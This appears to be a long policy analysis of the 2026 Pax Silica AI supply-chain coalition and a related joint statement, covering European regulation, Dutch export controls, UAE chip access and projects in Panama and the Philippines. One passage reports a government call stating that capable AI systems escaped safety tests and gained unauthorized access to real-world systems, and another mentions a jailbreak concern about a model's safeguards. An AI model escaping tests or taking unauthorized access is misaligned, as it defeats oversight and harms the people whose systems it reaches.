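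All three governments signed through their embassies, and Estonia sent its deputy head of mission, Inga Bowden. The UAE, by contrast, sent a minister of state along with the AI company G42, its subsidiary Core42 and the investment firm MGX, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026).

None of the three has joined Pax Silica since. Italy joined within weeks of signing the Statement, and Paraguay may have followed the same path more slowly. So signing can be a first step toward membership, but most of the 12 non-members had not joined by late November. Helberg told IANS that the coalition would keep growing "in a way that we think makes sense for the group". He did not explain what a government that had signed only the Statement would need to do to join.

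### What the signatories supply

Europe has the most signatories, with ten of the 29 known or probable ones. Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region have six each, and the Middle East has four. No African government is among the 29, though some could be among the six signatories that remain unidentified.

The signatories are strongest in chips. Gabriela thinks the Netherlands may be the most valuable member of Pax Silica to the United States, because of ASML's global monopoly. Samsung makes chips in South Korea, and the Taiwanese firm UMC has a plant in Singapore. Factories in the Philippines do the last steps: cutting up the finished wafers, then packaging and testing the chips. The country has done this work for foreign companies for more than 50 years, and electronics made up 54.6 percent of its exports in May 2026.

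The Netherlands and the Philippines have very different bargaining positions. Chipmakers can't easily replace ASML, so the Dutch government has something to withhold if a promise is broken. Packaging plants, like those in the Philippines, are easier to move. Gabriela argues that decades of this work brought the country low wages and little technology, and expects Pax Silica to prolong the arrangement. That may be too gloomy, since a country can use packaging as a base for more advanced work, but the Statement doesn't oblige foreign investors to help.

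The group also has plenty of raw materials. Australia mines lithium and rare earths, Chile has copper and lithium, Argentina has lithium, and Kazakhstan is the world's largest producer of uranium. The Philippines has nickel, copper, chromite and cobalt. The group is weaker in refining, which China dominates for many of these minerals. Mining in a friendly country doesn't reduce dependence on China if the ore still goes to a Chinese refinery.

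Qatar, the Emirates and Norway have both energy and capital to invest. Some of that capital was already going to other signatories. The Emirati company Masdar has a $15 billion renewable energy plan with the Philippine energy department, and Norway's Scatec works in the Philippines with Aboitiz Power. Gabriela expects Pax Silica to make such projects easier, but they show that this investment can happen without a joint statement.

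The signatories' shipping assets include the Panama Canal, the ports of Singapore and Rotterdam, and Greece's merchant fleet, one of the largest in the world. A country like Panama is useful to an AI partnership because of its role in shipping, even though it makes no chips.

The supply chain explains less about the smaller signatories, such as El Salvador and Armenia, which control no important link in it. Their signatures make the coalition look broader, which matters if Washington wants to show that many governments share its view of AI. Deccan Chronicle reported that Helberg described the Statement as an endorsement of a pro-growth approach to regulation, which any government can give regardless of its role in the supply chain.

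Politics probably also influenced who signed. The Latin American signatories include Argentina and El Salvador, whose presidents, Javier Milei and Nayib Bukele, are two of President Trump's closest allies in the region. Brazil and Mexico, which have far larger economies but left-wing presidents, are not known to have signed.

### Who is missing

China's absence is no surprise. The more awkward gaps are among countries that the United States would like to have on its side.

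Taiwan is the most important of them because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of its cobalt. Malaysia is a major center for chip packaging. Saudi Arabia is spending heavily on data centers. None of these five had joined Pax Silica, and none is known to have signed the Statement, though one or more could be among the six missing names.

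Eight of the EU's 27 member states are known or probable signatories. France, home of the model developer Mistral, is not among them, and neither are Spain and Poland. Before the EU joined Pax Silica, the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank, argued that Europe's lack of a cohesive chip policy reduces its bargaining power, and that a fragmented Europe is easier for the United States to manage. The Statement fits that description, because several European governments signed a text about AI regulation while the EU itself, which writes most of the rules they apply, probably did not.

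The best-known complaint concerns Canada and Mexico. The criticism Bean reports is about Pax Silica, whose Declaration neither country had signed by late November. It doesn't show whether either country signed the Statement.

Canada may have signed, since Gabriela calls it an observer country and, according to the Armenian account, observers signed alongside members. But no Canadian announcement of a signature has surfaced, and Canada would have had little reason to keep quiet about signing such a mild text. The case that Mexico signed is weaker still, because it was not even a guest at the first summit.

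The criticism that the group leaves out Canada and Mexico is strong. A group that aims to secure the AI supply chain, and that admits El Salvador, needs a reason to omit the two countries whose mines and factories are most closely tied to American ones. Canada has nickel, cobalt, uranium, cheap hydroelectric power and some of the world's leading AI researchers, and factories in Mexico assemble many of the servers that American data centers use.

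Strained relations are a better explanation for the two neighbors' absence than their existing trade agreement with the United States. Trump's tariffs and his talk of making Canada the 51st state have made it hard for a Canadian government to join an American-led project. "Excluded" may therefore be the wrong word for Canada, which could have stayed out by choice. A non-binding declaration might add little to a trade agreement, but Australia, Chile, Israel, Panama, Singapore and South Korea also have free trade agreements with the United States, and all six joined Pax Silica.

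In practice, Canadian companies can take part without their government's signature. The Canadian company OceanaGold produced about a tenth of the Philippines' gold in 2024 and also mines copper there. According to Gabriela, it recently pledged $1.9 billion to keep operating in Nueva Vizcaya province until 2037, despite intense local opposition.

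## The European signatories and the promise on regulation

The European signatories of the Statement had a great deal of AI law to reconsider when they promised to support regulation that favors innovation, while most other signatories had little. Any effect of the promise should therefore be visible in Europe. Eight of the ten known or probable European signatories belong to the EU and apply its AI Act, the first comprehensive law on the technology. Of the other two, Norway adopts most EU market law, and the United Kingdom is outside the system.

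### Which text the EU signed

The EU itself almost certainly signed only the Pax Silica Declaration. It signed on 25 June after months of internal deliberation, according to MLex's *EU joins US-initiative to bolster AI tech supply chains* (2026).

The EU's procedure makes a second signature unlikely. The Commission needs the member states' approval before it signs even a non-binding text with a foreign government, and for Pax Silica that approval took about three months. The Commission wanted a mandate to negotiate an instrument that would let the EU join, as Paulic explains in *Semiconductors*, an article for the news service Agence Europe. A joint text with Washington on how to regulate AI would have been more sensitive, and the Commission could hardly have won approval for one without anybody in Brussels noticing.

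The member states signed individually. Five of them, including Germany and the Netherlands, very probably signed both texts, while Estonia, Italy and probably Portugal signed only the Statement in June. France has not announced that it signed either text itself.

The European governments that made the promise on regulation can't keep much of it on their own. The AI Act applies directly in every member state. Only the Commission, which seems to have stayed out of the Statement, can propose changes to the Act, and the governments then decide on them together with the European Parliament. Germany can vote for lighter rules in Brussels and be lenient in the tasks the Act leaves to national authorities, but it can't repeal an article.

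### The argument over joining

On 27 March 2026 the member states' representatives failed to approve the Commission's mandate. Most of them supported it, but France would have voted against it, according to Paulic's sources. French officials feared that Pax Silica would mainly serve American economic interests, that Washington would run it, and that American technology would dominate the result.

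Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* that by June France was presenting the initiative as an attempt to colonize Europe. Paris disputes that it alone held up the mandate, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*. Several other capitals did ask who would govern the grouping, how it related to the G7, and whether it could limit the EU's freedom over export controls and foreign investment screening. They had some reason to ask, since the signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* intend to enhance "investment security" and cooperate to protect sensitive technologies.

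Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favor and wanted the EU to present a united front toward Washington. The Commission argued that joining as a bloc would help it coordinate with like-minded partners and create openings for European companies. Several governments had already joined Pax Silica on their own, so France could no longer keep Europe out, only stop the EU from joining as a bloc. After consulting the State Department, the Commission assured governments that the Declaration was a political statement that would not interfere with the EU's internal decisions.

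The assurance was accurate but dealt with only part of the worry, because Washington can put pressure on European rules without a treaty. *Trump II and Digital Governance* (Velliet, 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, lists the tools Washington was already using by April, including embassy investigations, entry bans, social media campaigns and threats of tariffs or export controls. The United States could use all of these whether or not the EU signed.

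Purchases lock Europe into American technology and export controls far more than declarations do, though critics of the accession, in The Next Web's account, think that it ties Europe to an AI stack and an export-control regime that Americans define. The EU was already set to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips under its trade agreement with the United States, Bertuzzi notes.

In announcing its signature, the European Commission cited the need for secure silicon supply chains, better coordination among allies and new business for European firms. It also mentioned its own technological sovereignty package, but not regulation. It had presented the package on 3 June, the day EU ambassadors were due to approve joining Pax Silica. The package covers chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software, according to the Commission's *Strengthening Europe's tech sovereignty* (2026).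 Bertuzzi expected it to include steps to keep the most sensitive public-sector cloud applications in Europe.

The Commission has a decent defence for joining an American-led grouping while trying to rely less on American suppliers, although the two aims look contradictory and Helberg's essay against digital sovereignty made them look more so. The founders of Pax Silica wrote that they wanted to reduce "excessive dependencies" but named no country, so the EU can apply the phrase to American cloud companies as well as to Chinese refineries.

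A week after the summit, an EU delegation was in the United States to plan a technology dialogue on frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the EU's representative said it had "one clear line": "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation." EU countries worried about regulatory autonomy again in November, when Washington tried to turn Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact. They also objected to vague definitions and to the terminology on superintelligence, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

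### The Netherlands and ASML

The Dutch government had a concrete reason to fear losing control over export policy. ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Netherlands has not allowed their export to China. Chinese chipmakers have bought many of its immersion machines, an older type that prints with deep ultraviolet light through a thin film of water.

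In April 2026 members of both parties in the US Congress proposed the Match Act, which would restrict that trade. It would ban exports of immersion machines (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). It would also put pressure on the Netherlands to limit the maintenance of ASML machines already in China, IO+ reported in May in *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026). Limiting maintenance could hurt Chinese factories more quickly than a sales ban, because lithography machines need regular servicing and spare parts.

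On 23 June, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress in Washington to object to the bill on chip exports to China, Sterling and Alper report in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. He nonetheless signed the Pax Silica Declaration the next day with Helberg beside him, according to the Dutch government's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026). The Netherlands was therefore not one of the declaration's founding signatories.

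The Dutch government said it joined to strengthen economic security, make supply chains more resilient from raw materials to finished products, and keep the country's leading role in the chip sector. It may also have hoped that joining would earn some goodwill in Congress, though it did not say so.

The wording of the Pax Silica Declaration suits the Dutch position. Its signatories see the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies, which means each country enforces its own licensing decisions. The Match Act would instead force allies to align with American controls, so Sjoerdsma could oppose the bill and sign the Declaration without contradicting himself.

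But the formula doesn't protect him either. A State Department official signed the Declaration for the United States, but Congress can still pass any export law. The Statement helps the Dutch even less, because its signatories promised nothing about export controls.

The Match Act could affect more than ASML's sales. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns that it could disrupt the supply of memory chips made in China. The shortage would affect large cloud companies and electronics makers, and it could slow Europe's own AI plans. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has before. In April it combined several scattered legal tools for doing so.

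American policy was also inconsistent. While Congress considered stopping sales of Dutch machines to China, the US government had approved the sale of some high-end Nvidia chips there, as Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key win* (2026) points out. A Dutch official could fairly ask why allies should give up sales to China when American companies are allowed to continue some of theirs.

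### The AI Act as a test

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and applies it in stages, two of which were in force by the June summit. Since February 2025 the Act has banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. Since August 2025 developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had to document how those models work and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

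The largest stage, due on 2 August 2026, covered "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Their makers would have had to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Act's transparency rules still took effect on 2 August. Among other things, they require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine.

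The Commission also gained its powers over general-purpose models that day. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, three weeks before Pax Silica existed and seven months before anyone signed the Statement. The Statement therefore cannot have prompted the proposal, although the EU completed the Omnibus in the same summer as the signing. The Commission's main practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late.

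Pressure for lighter rules had begun even earlier. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment described critics who believed that Europe's fixation on rules would deepen its industrial weaknesses and put off investors. Much of the pressure came from inside Europe, and it continued after the delay. In October 2026 a group of European entrepreneurs and scientists published an open letter, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), whose first priority was "Simplification over Suffocation".

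American pressure may have contributed too. Velliet's study describes a campaign to weaken European digital rules that was well under way before the Statement. It is hard to tell how much the campaign influenced the Omnibus, since European companies were asking for many of the same changes. Either way, the Statement came too late to have caused it. At most, the Statement gave European governments an occasion to endorse a course the EU had already chosen.

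Those governments could make a fair case that the AI Act itself keeps the promise. The signatories of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* want people and companies to be able to "test, deploy, and scale" AI, and the Act requires every member state to have a regulatory sandbox, where a company can try out a product under an authority's supervision. The Trump administration also likes the idea. *How America First AI Holds an Open Hand to Europe*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, counts sandboxes among the European ideas in the administration's AI plan.

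But almost any European policy passes this test. The Statement's wording fits both the 16-month delay, which loosened the rules, and the new fines, which tightened them.

American officials' own policy makes it clearer what they meant by the clause. On 2 June, three weeks before the summit, President Trump signed an order under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before its release. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. By that standard, the clause should discourage countries from having a regulator that can take a model off the market.

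### What else these governments signed

The same governments have signed three other recent texts on AI, two of them in Paris. The first came out of France's AI Action Summit in February 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reported that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. CEPA quotes this line, and Helberg's slogans echo it.

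Computer Weekly counted 61 signatory countries. The list on the Canadian Prime Minister's website has 60 names, two of which are the EU and the African Union Commission. China is on the list, as are 18 of the 29 known or probable signatories of the Statement, including every European one except the United Kingdom.

The Paris signatories of February 2025 wanted AI to be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical and safe. They wanted to avoid concentrated markets and coordinate international governance, and they reaffirmed their commitment to the UN dialogue set out in the Global Digital Compact, to which Helberg wanted an American alternative. A government could still consistently sign both texts, because the Statement does not mention the UN and the Paris signatories also wanted innovation in AI to thrive.

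The September 2026 *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* is harder to reconcile with American policy. In it, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing before a model's release and assessment by qualified outside experts. They also wanted UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards and verify compliance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, names the leaders of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Australia and Singapore among the signatories. All six countries probably signed the Statement three months earlier. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the September call.

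In November President Macron hosted the signing of a third text. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls it a "call", and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) calls it a declaration. The six governments that signed on 9 November were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Bahrain certainly also signed the Statement, and Finland, the Netherlands and Norway very probably did.

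The table shows how the European signatures overlap. "Inferred" means the same as in the list of signatories above, and "unconfirmed" means that Stanciuc does not name the country either way.

| Government | Pax Silica Declaration | The Statement | Paris, February 2025 | Call for control, September 2026 | Paris, 9 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes, through the Commission | No |
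| Estonia | No, observer | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed | No |
| Finland | Yes | Inferred | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Only through the EU | No known signature | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Inferred | Yes | Yes | No |
| Greece | Yes | Inferred | Yes | Unconfirmed | No |
| Italy | Yes, in July | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed | No |
| Netherlands | Yes | Inferred | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Norway | Yes | Inferred | Yes | Yes | Yes |
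| Portugal | No | Probable | Yes | Unconfirmed | No |
| Sweden | Yes | Inferred | Yes | Unconfirmed | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Inferred | No | No | No |

The November signatories use firmer verbs than the Statement does. They "commit" to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and they agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also commit to ensuring "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities, with independent evaluators. The risks they name, none of which the Statement mentions, include cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over the models.

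On paper, the commitments don't conflict. The November signatories also want wide adoption of AI and a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", which most investors would welcome. A Norwegian or Dutch minister can argue that strict tests for a handful of frontier models are compatible with light rules for the thousands of companies that build on them, a position that is coherent and probably sensible.

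Mandatory testing conflicts with the American reading of the Statement. Washington may have hoped that 35 signatures would keep its partners away from such testing, but at least six of them were probably asking for it by September. Events may partly explain this. The September signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems, which may have made governments more worried over the summer. But none of these governments appears to have treated the June text as an obstacle.

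The United Kingdom has stayed closest to the US position. It refused to sign the 2025 Paris text, joined Pax Silica on the first day and signed neither of the autumn texts. But its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency. The November Paris text remains open for signature. Its 9 November list of signatories includes Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI but not the US government.

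## The United Arab Emirates and access to American chips and models

For the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the Statement's clauses on compute, data centers and joint exports probably mattered more than the clause on regulation. The country has money and energy but depends on American chips and models, and the US government decides who gets them. If the Statement improved anyone's access, the change should be easy to see in the UAE.

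### What the UAE had before June 2026

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments launched the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership and unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt data center campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is a project of the Emirati AI company G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, according to the UAE's ambassador in Washington (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025).

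In exchange, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate data centers in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Emirati organizations that buy restricted American technology must also accept regular audits, outside checks and oversight by both governments.

The chips still came slowly. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that in October 2025 the US government approved exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, while G42's licenses remained "in limbo". Later that year the Commerce Department approved Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42, provided that G42 met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the department to publish those requirements so that other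 buyers would know what to aim for.

G42 received its approval before the UAE joined Pax Silica on 14 January 2026, so the approval can't have been a result of membership. Almheiri (2026), the embassy's commercial attaché, writes in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* that the first advanced chips arrived in May, a month before the summit.

### The building site

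Construction of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion project, began in 2025. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a public video. The site is close to an air base that hosts American troops.

By September the UAE was redesigning the campus, six people familiar with the plans told Reuters. Four of them expected a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile site. Officials were considering air defenses and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive military data inside mountains. The first gigawatt was expected to go ahead with some added protection. G42 told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned".

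Accounts differ on how much capacity should be running by the end of 2026. Almheiri wrote in July that the campus would bring 500 megawatts online in 2026. Reuters gave 200 megawatts for Stargate UAE alone, so the larger figure may include other buildings on the campus. On 17 November, IT Business Net's newswire item *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described the 200 megawatts as due in 2026.

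The Statement did not affect any of these dates. The two governments set the 2026 target 13 months before anyone signed the Statement, and Iranian missiles have been the main new obstacle since then.

### G42's offer to track the chips

American officials worry that chips sold to the Gulf will end up serving China. Smugglers can move the chips to China, but Chinese companies can also rent them over the internet. Inspectors can detect smuggling by counting the chips in a data center, but a count won't show whether Chinese companies are renting them.

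On 23 February 2026 G42 proposed a system meant to deal with both. As G42 described it, the system has four parts:

1. G42 verifies where each restricted American chip is and who physically controls it.
2. The chips run inside G42's "Regulated Technology Environment". G42 screens the staff, limits who can enter the buildings and log in to the machines, records activity continuously, and separates the restricted systems from others.
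3. Cryptographic tools track the work that the chips do, down to the "token", presumably the small piece of text that a model reads or writes. The aim is to verify where each job came from and whether the user had permission to run it.
4. All this gives officials a "common operating picture", a continuous view of where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. G42 would also set up formal channels for talking to regulators.

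The third part is the most ambitious, but G42 published no technical design for it. G42 would also be monitoring itself, so unless American officials can check the records independently, they have to trust the company not to leave anything out.

G42 offered the system as a blueprint for other Pax Silica countries. The next day, Helberg welcomed it before a House committee, calling it "a pilot for a potential model on a voluntary basis", according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026). Asked about Emirati dealings with China, he said that the UAE had worked to address American concerns and that Washington has similar worries about the "vast majority" of its partners.

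The UAE Embassy's overview, *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, describes G42 as still "piloting" the system. Almheiri writes as if it already works, so some version may be running. But there is no sign that the United States has made it a condition for buying chips or asked other Pax Silica members to copy it.

### The July rule

The UAE got much better access to American chips on 10 July, two weeks after the summit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued a rule that lets some buyers in the UAE receive advanced AI chips without a license (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026).

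| Buyer in the UAE | Treatment since 10 July 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license needed |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No license needed, but the approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | License needed, though BIS intends to review applications "favorably" |
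| Other companies, including state-owned ones and government contractors | License needed |

The law firm Morgan Lewis stresses in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the change is not a general easing of controls on AI chips. BIS had been enforcing its license requirement for the most advanced chips only against certain groups of countries. It removed the UAE from the group that had triggered the requirement but kept the requirement for the UAE, with exceptions for those named on the list.

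Still, easing export controls for the UAE is a concrete way to "expand access to AI compute." BIS mentioned neither the Statement nor Pax Silica when it explained the decision, although the timing might suggest a connection. It cited the UAE's help in the war against Iran, its status as a major defense partner, its own export controls, its investments in the United States and the May 2025 AI deal. BIS added in its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to match its investment at home with investment in American data centers.

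Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the rule and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. The investment is another possible but unproven explanation for MGX's favorable reviews, and it has nothing to do with what the UAE signed in June.

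Among the UAE's neighbors, Qatar had signed both texts and Bahrain only the Statement, but the July rule gave neither country anything. Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become the template if Washington extends similar treatment to other partners.

Diplomatic goodwill could matter more for the next companies that apply to join the list. Any company in the UAE can ask to be added, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The State Department runs Pax Silica, so it might look more favorably on a company from a member country.

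The State Department also has a "concierge" service meant to help Pax Silica signatories buy American AI equipment. The UAE qualifies, but a government that signed only the Statement, such as Bahrain's, apparently does not. The service's results are unclear. BIS does not mention it in the July rule, nor does Almheiri in her account of the chip deliveries. Such help can make a purchase easier to arrange, but the Commerce Department still decides whether the buyer needs a license and whether to grant one.

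### Losing the models for 18 days

Access to American chips doesn't help a customer who is barred from the American model it wants. On 12 June, less than two weeks before the summit, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

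Anthropic understood that officials feared a "jailbreak", a way around a safeguard that stops Fable 5 from helping people find weaknesses in software. That concern is reasonable, but the order distinguished users by nationality, so it treated an Emirati ministry like any other foreign user. It did so even though the UAE has a stake in Anthropic, which Almheiri lists among the country's investments.

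The order was still in force when delegates arrived in Washington, but the government partly relaxed it on 26 June, the summit's second day. Lutnick wrote in a letter, reported by Fortune (2026), that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These partners were American organizations, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), and not the signatories of the Statement.

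Lutnick withdrew the restrictions entirely on 30 June. He told Anthropic in a letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that it no longer needed a license to export either model. Access began to return the next day. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

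When The National asked about the Anthropic order during the summit, a State Department representative replied that the United States can protect critical technologies and still pursue "technology dominance". The representative added that Pax Silica is "built exactly on that understanding".

In general, a government is right to sell most of its technology abroad and hold back the dangerous part, and most of the Statement's signatories would want it to. But a partner that has built a public service on an American model also needs to know how much warning it will get before losing access, and in June there was no warning.

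The episode doesn't seem to have deterred the UAE, which has few alternatives because it has already given up Chinese AI. In early November, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services, and funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

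### The November rule

On 19 November a new BIS rule took effect that restricts the rental of American chips to Chinese companies. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to these companies. The rule also covers customers from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains the rule.

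The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, reach that total, so even a fairly small data center can meet the threshold. Operators can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's computing across linked sites, because BIS adds the sites together. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

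G42's July approval does not exempt it from this license requirement. BIS had warned that the approval would not override requirements based on how a buyer uses the chips, and this is one of them. The practical effect on G42 may be small, since the UAE had already agreed to cut its AI ties with China. But G42 had also offered to show American officials who was using its chips, and BIS addressed the same concern by requiring everyone to get a license instead of relying on continuous tracking.

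The rule was harsher on Singapore, which was a founding signatory of the Pax Silica Declaration and very probably signed the Statement too. BIS began to require licenses for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Of the five, only Singapore belongs to Pax Silica.

BIS made an exception for American companies. A buyer in any of the five countries doesn't need a license if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. A data center in Singapore can therefore get chips more easily if it belongs to Microsoft than if it belongs to a Singaporean firm.

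Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to the American authorities (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). A government spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026).

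Part of the explanation may be who wrote the rule. BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council in its announcement but did not mention the State Department, where Helberg runs Pax Silica. Partners who sign texts with one part of the American government remain exposed to decisions by other parts.

### Exporting AI from Abu Dhabi

The UAE also wants to sell AI to other countries. In October, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible Emirati export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. American chips and models would run in the UAE on local power, and customers abroad would pay to use them. This is among the closest of the signatories' plans to the Statement's idea of jointly exporting "our AI stack".

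The July rule makes that business hard to plan. G42 and Core42 will automatically keep their approval after 6 April 2027 only if they "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define the phrase. It could mean anything from a new place of incorporation to American ownership, which would be a remarkable requirement for a company that the UAE's national security adviser controls.

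Becoming American would have other advantages for G42. It might let G42 join the US export program, which appears to exclude foreign companies, and it could spare G42 the new license requirement if it builds in Singapore or Malaysia. But the exporter would then be an American company, with the UAE as its host and investor. If G42 and Core42 stay Emirati, they will have to ask BIS to renew their status through the same case-by-case process as any other Emirati company.

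## Panama and the Philippines: money, shipping and factories

Panama and the Philippines have far less money to invest in AI than the Emirates do, so American funding matters more to them. Each has a major Pax Silica project. In Panama, the United States wants to speed up shipments of AI goods. In the Philippines, the two governments have planned a 4,000-acre industrial hub.

Both countries very probably signed the Statement, although the evidence is indirect. The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April, and Panama joined during the June summit, as Panamá América's *Panamá oficializa su adhesión a Pax Silica para impulsar la innovación* (2026) reported. By Gabriela's count, all but one of Pax Silica's members signed the Statement.

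Congress appropriates money for American aid, a department commits part of it by signing an award, and the recipient draws on the award as work proceeds. Officials often announce a sum long before the last of these stages. The table shows where four projects stood in early December 2026.

| Project | Money announced | Money approved | Spent or built | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pax Pass, Panama | $50 million in US aid | No known award | No known spending | Pax Silica |
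| Investor consortium | $250 million in US aid, plus money from private and state investors | Amount unknown | Amount unknown | Pax Silica |
| Foundry School | No known figure | US support for partners still only planned | Launched in September | Pax Silica, with Stanford University |
| New Clark City hub, Philippines | No known US figure | No signed deal | No known construction | Pax Silica, plus a US-Philippine deal still under negotiation |

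None of the four is based on the Statement. The US government announced its contribution to the consortium in March and the hub in April, before the Statement, and officials describe the other two as Pax Silica projects.

### How Pax Pass should work

Helberg told the June summit that Pax Pass would help partners ship valuable AI goods through Panama. The Indian news agency ANI quotes his speech at length in *US Launches PaxPass to Speed Up AI Goods Flow* (2026). The State Department's call for bids, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), uses the name "Silicon Highway" instead and explains the plan in more detail.

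A company that sends a container of server parts through Panama already has to file customs data, including a cargo list. Pax Pass would collect these filings, compare them with optional documents such as commercial invoices, and give the shipment a risk score. If the invoice shows 400 processors and the cargo list shows 40, the system should alert the customs, tax and port authorities.

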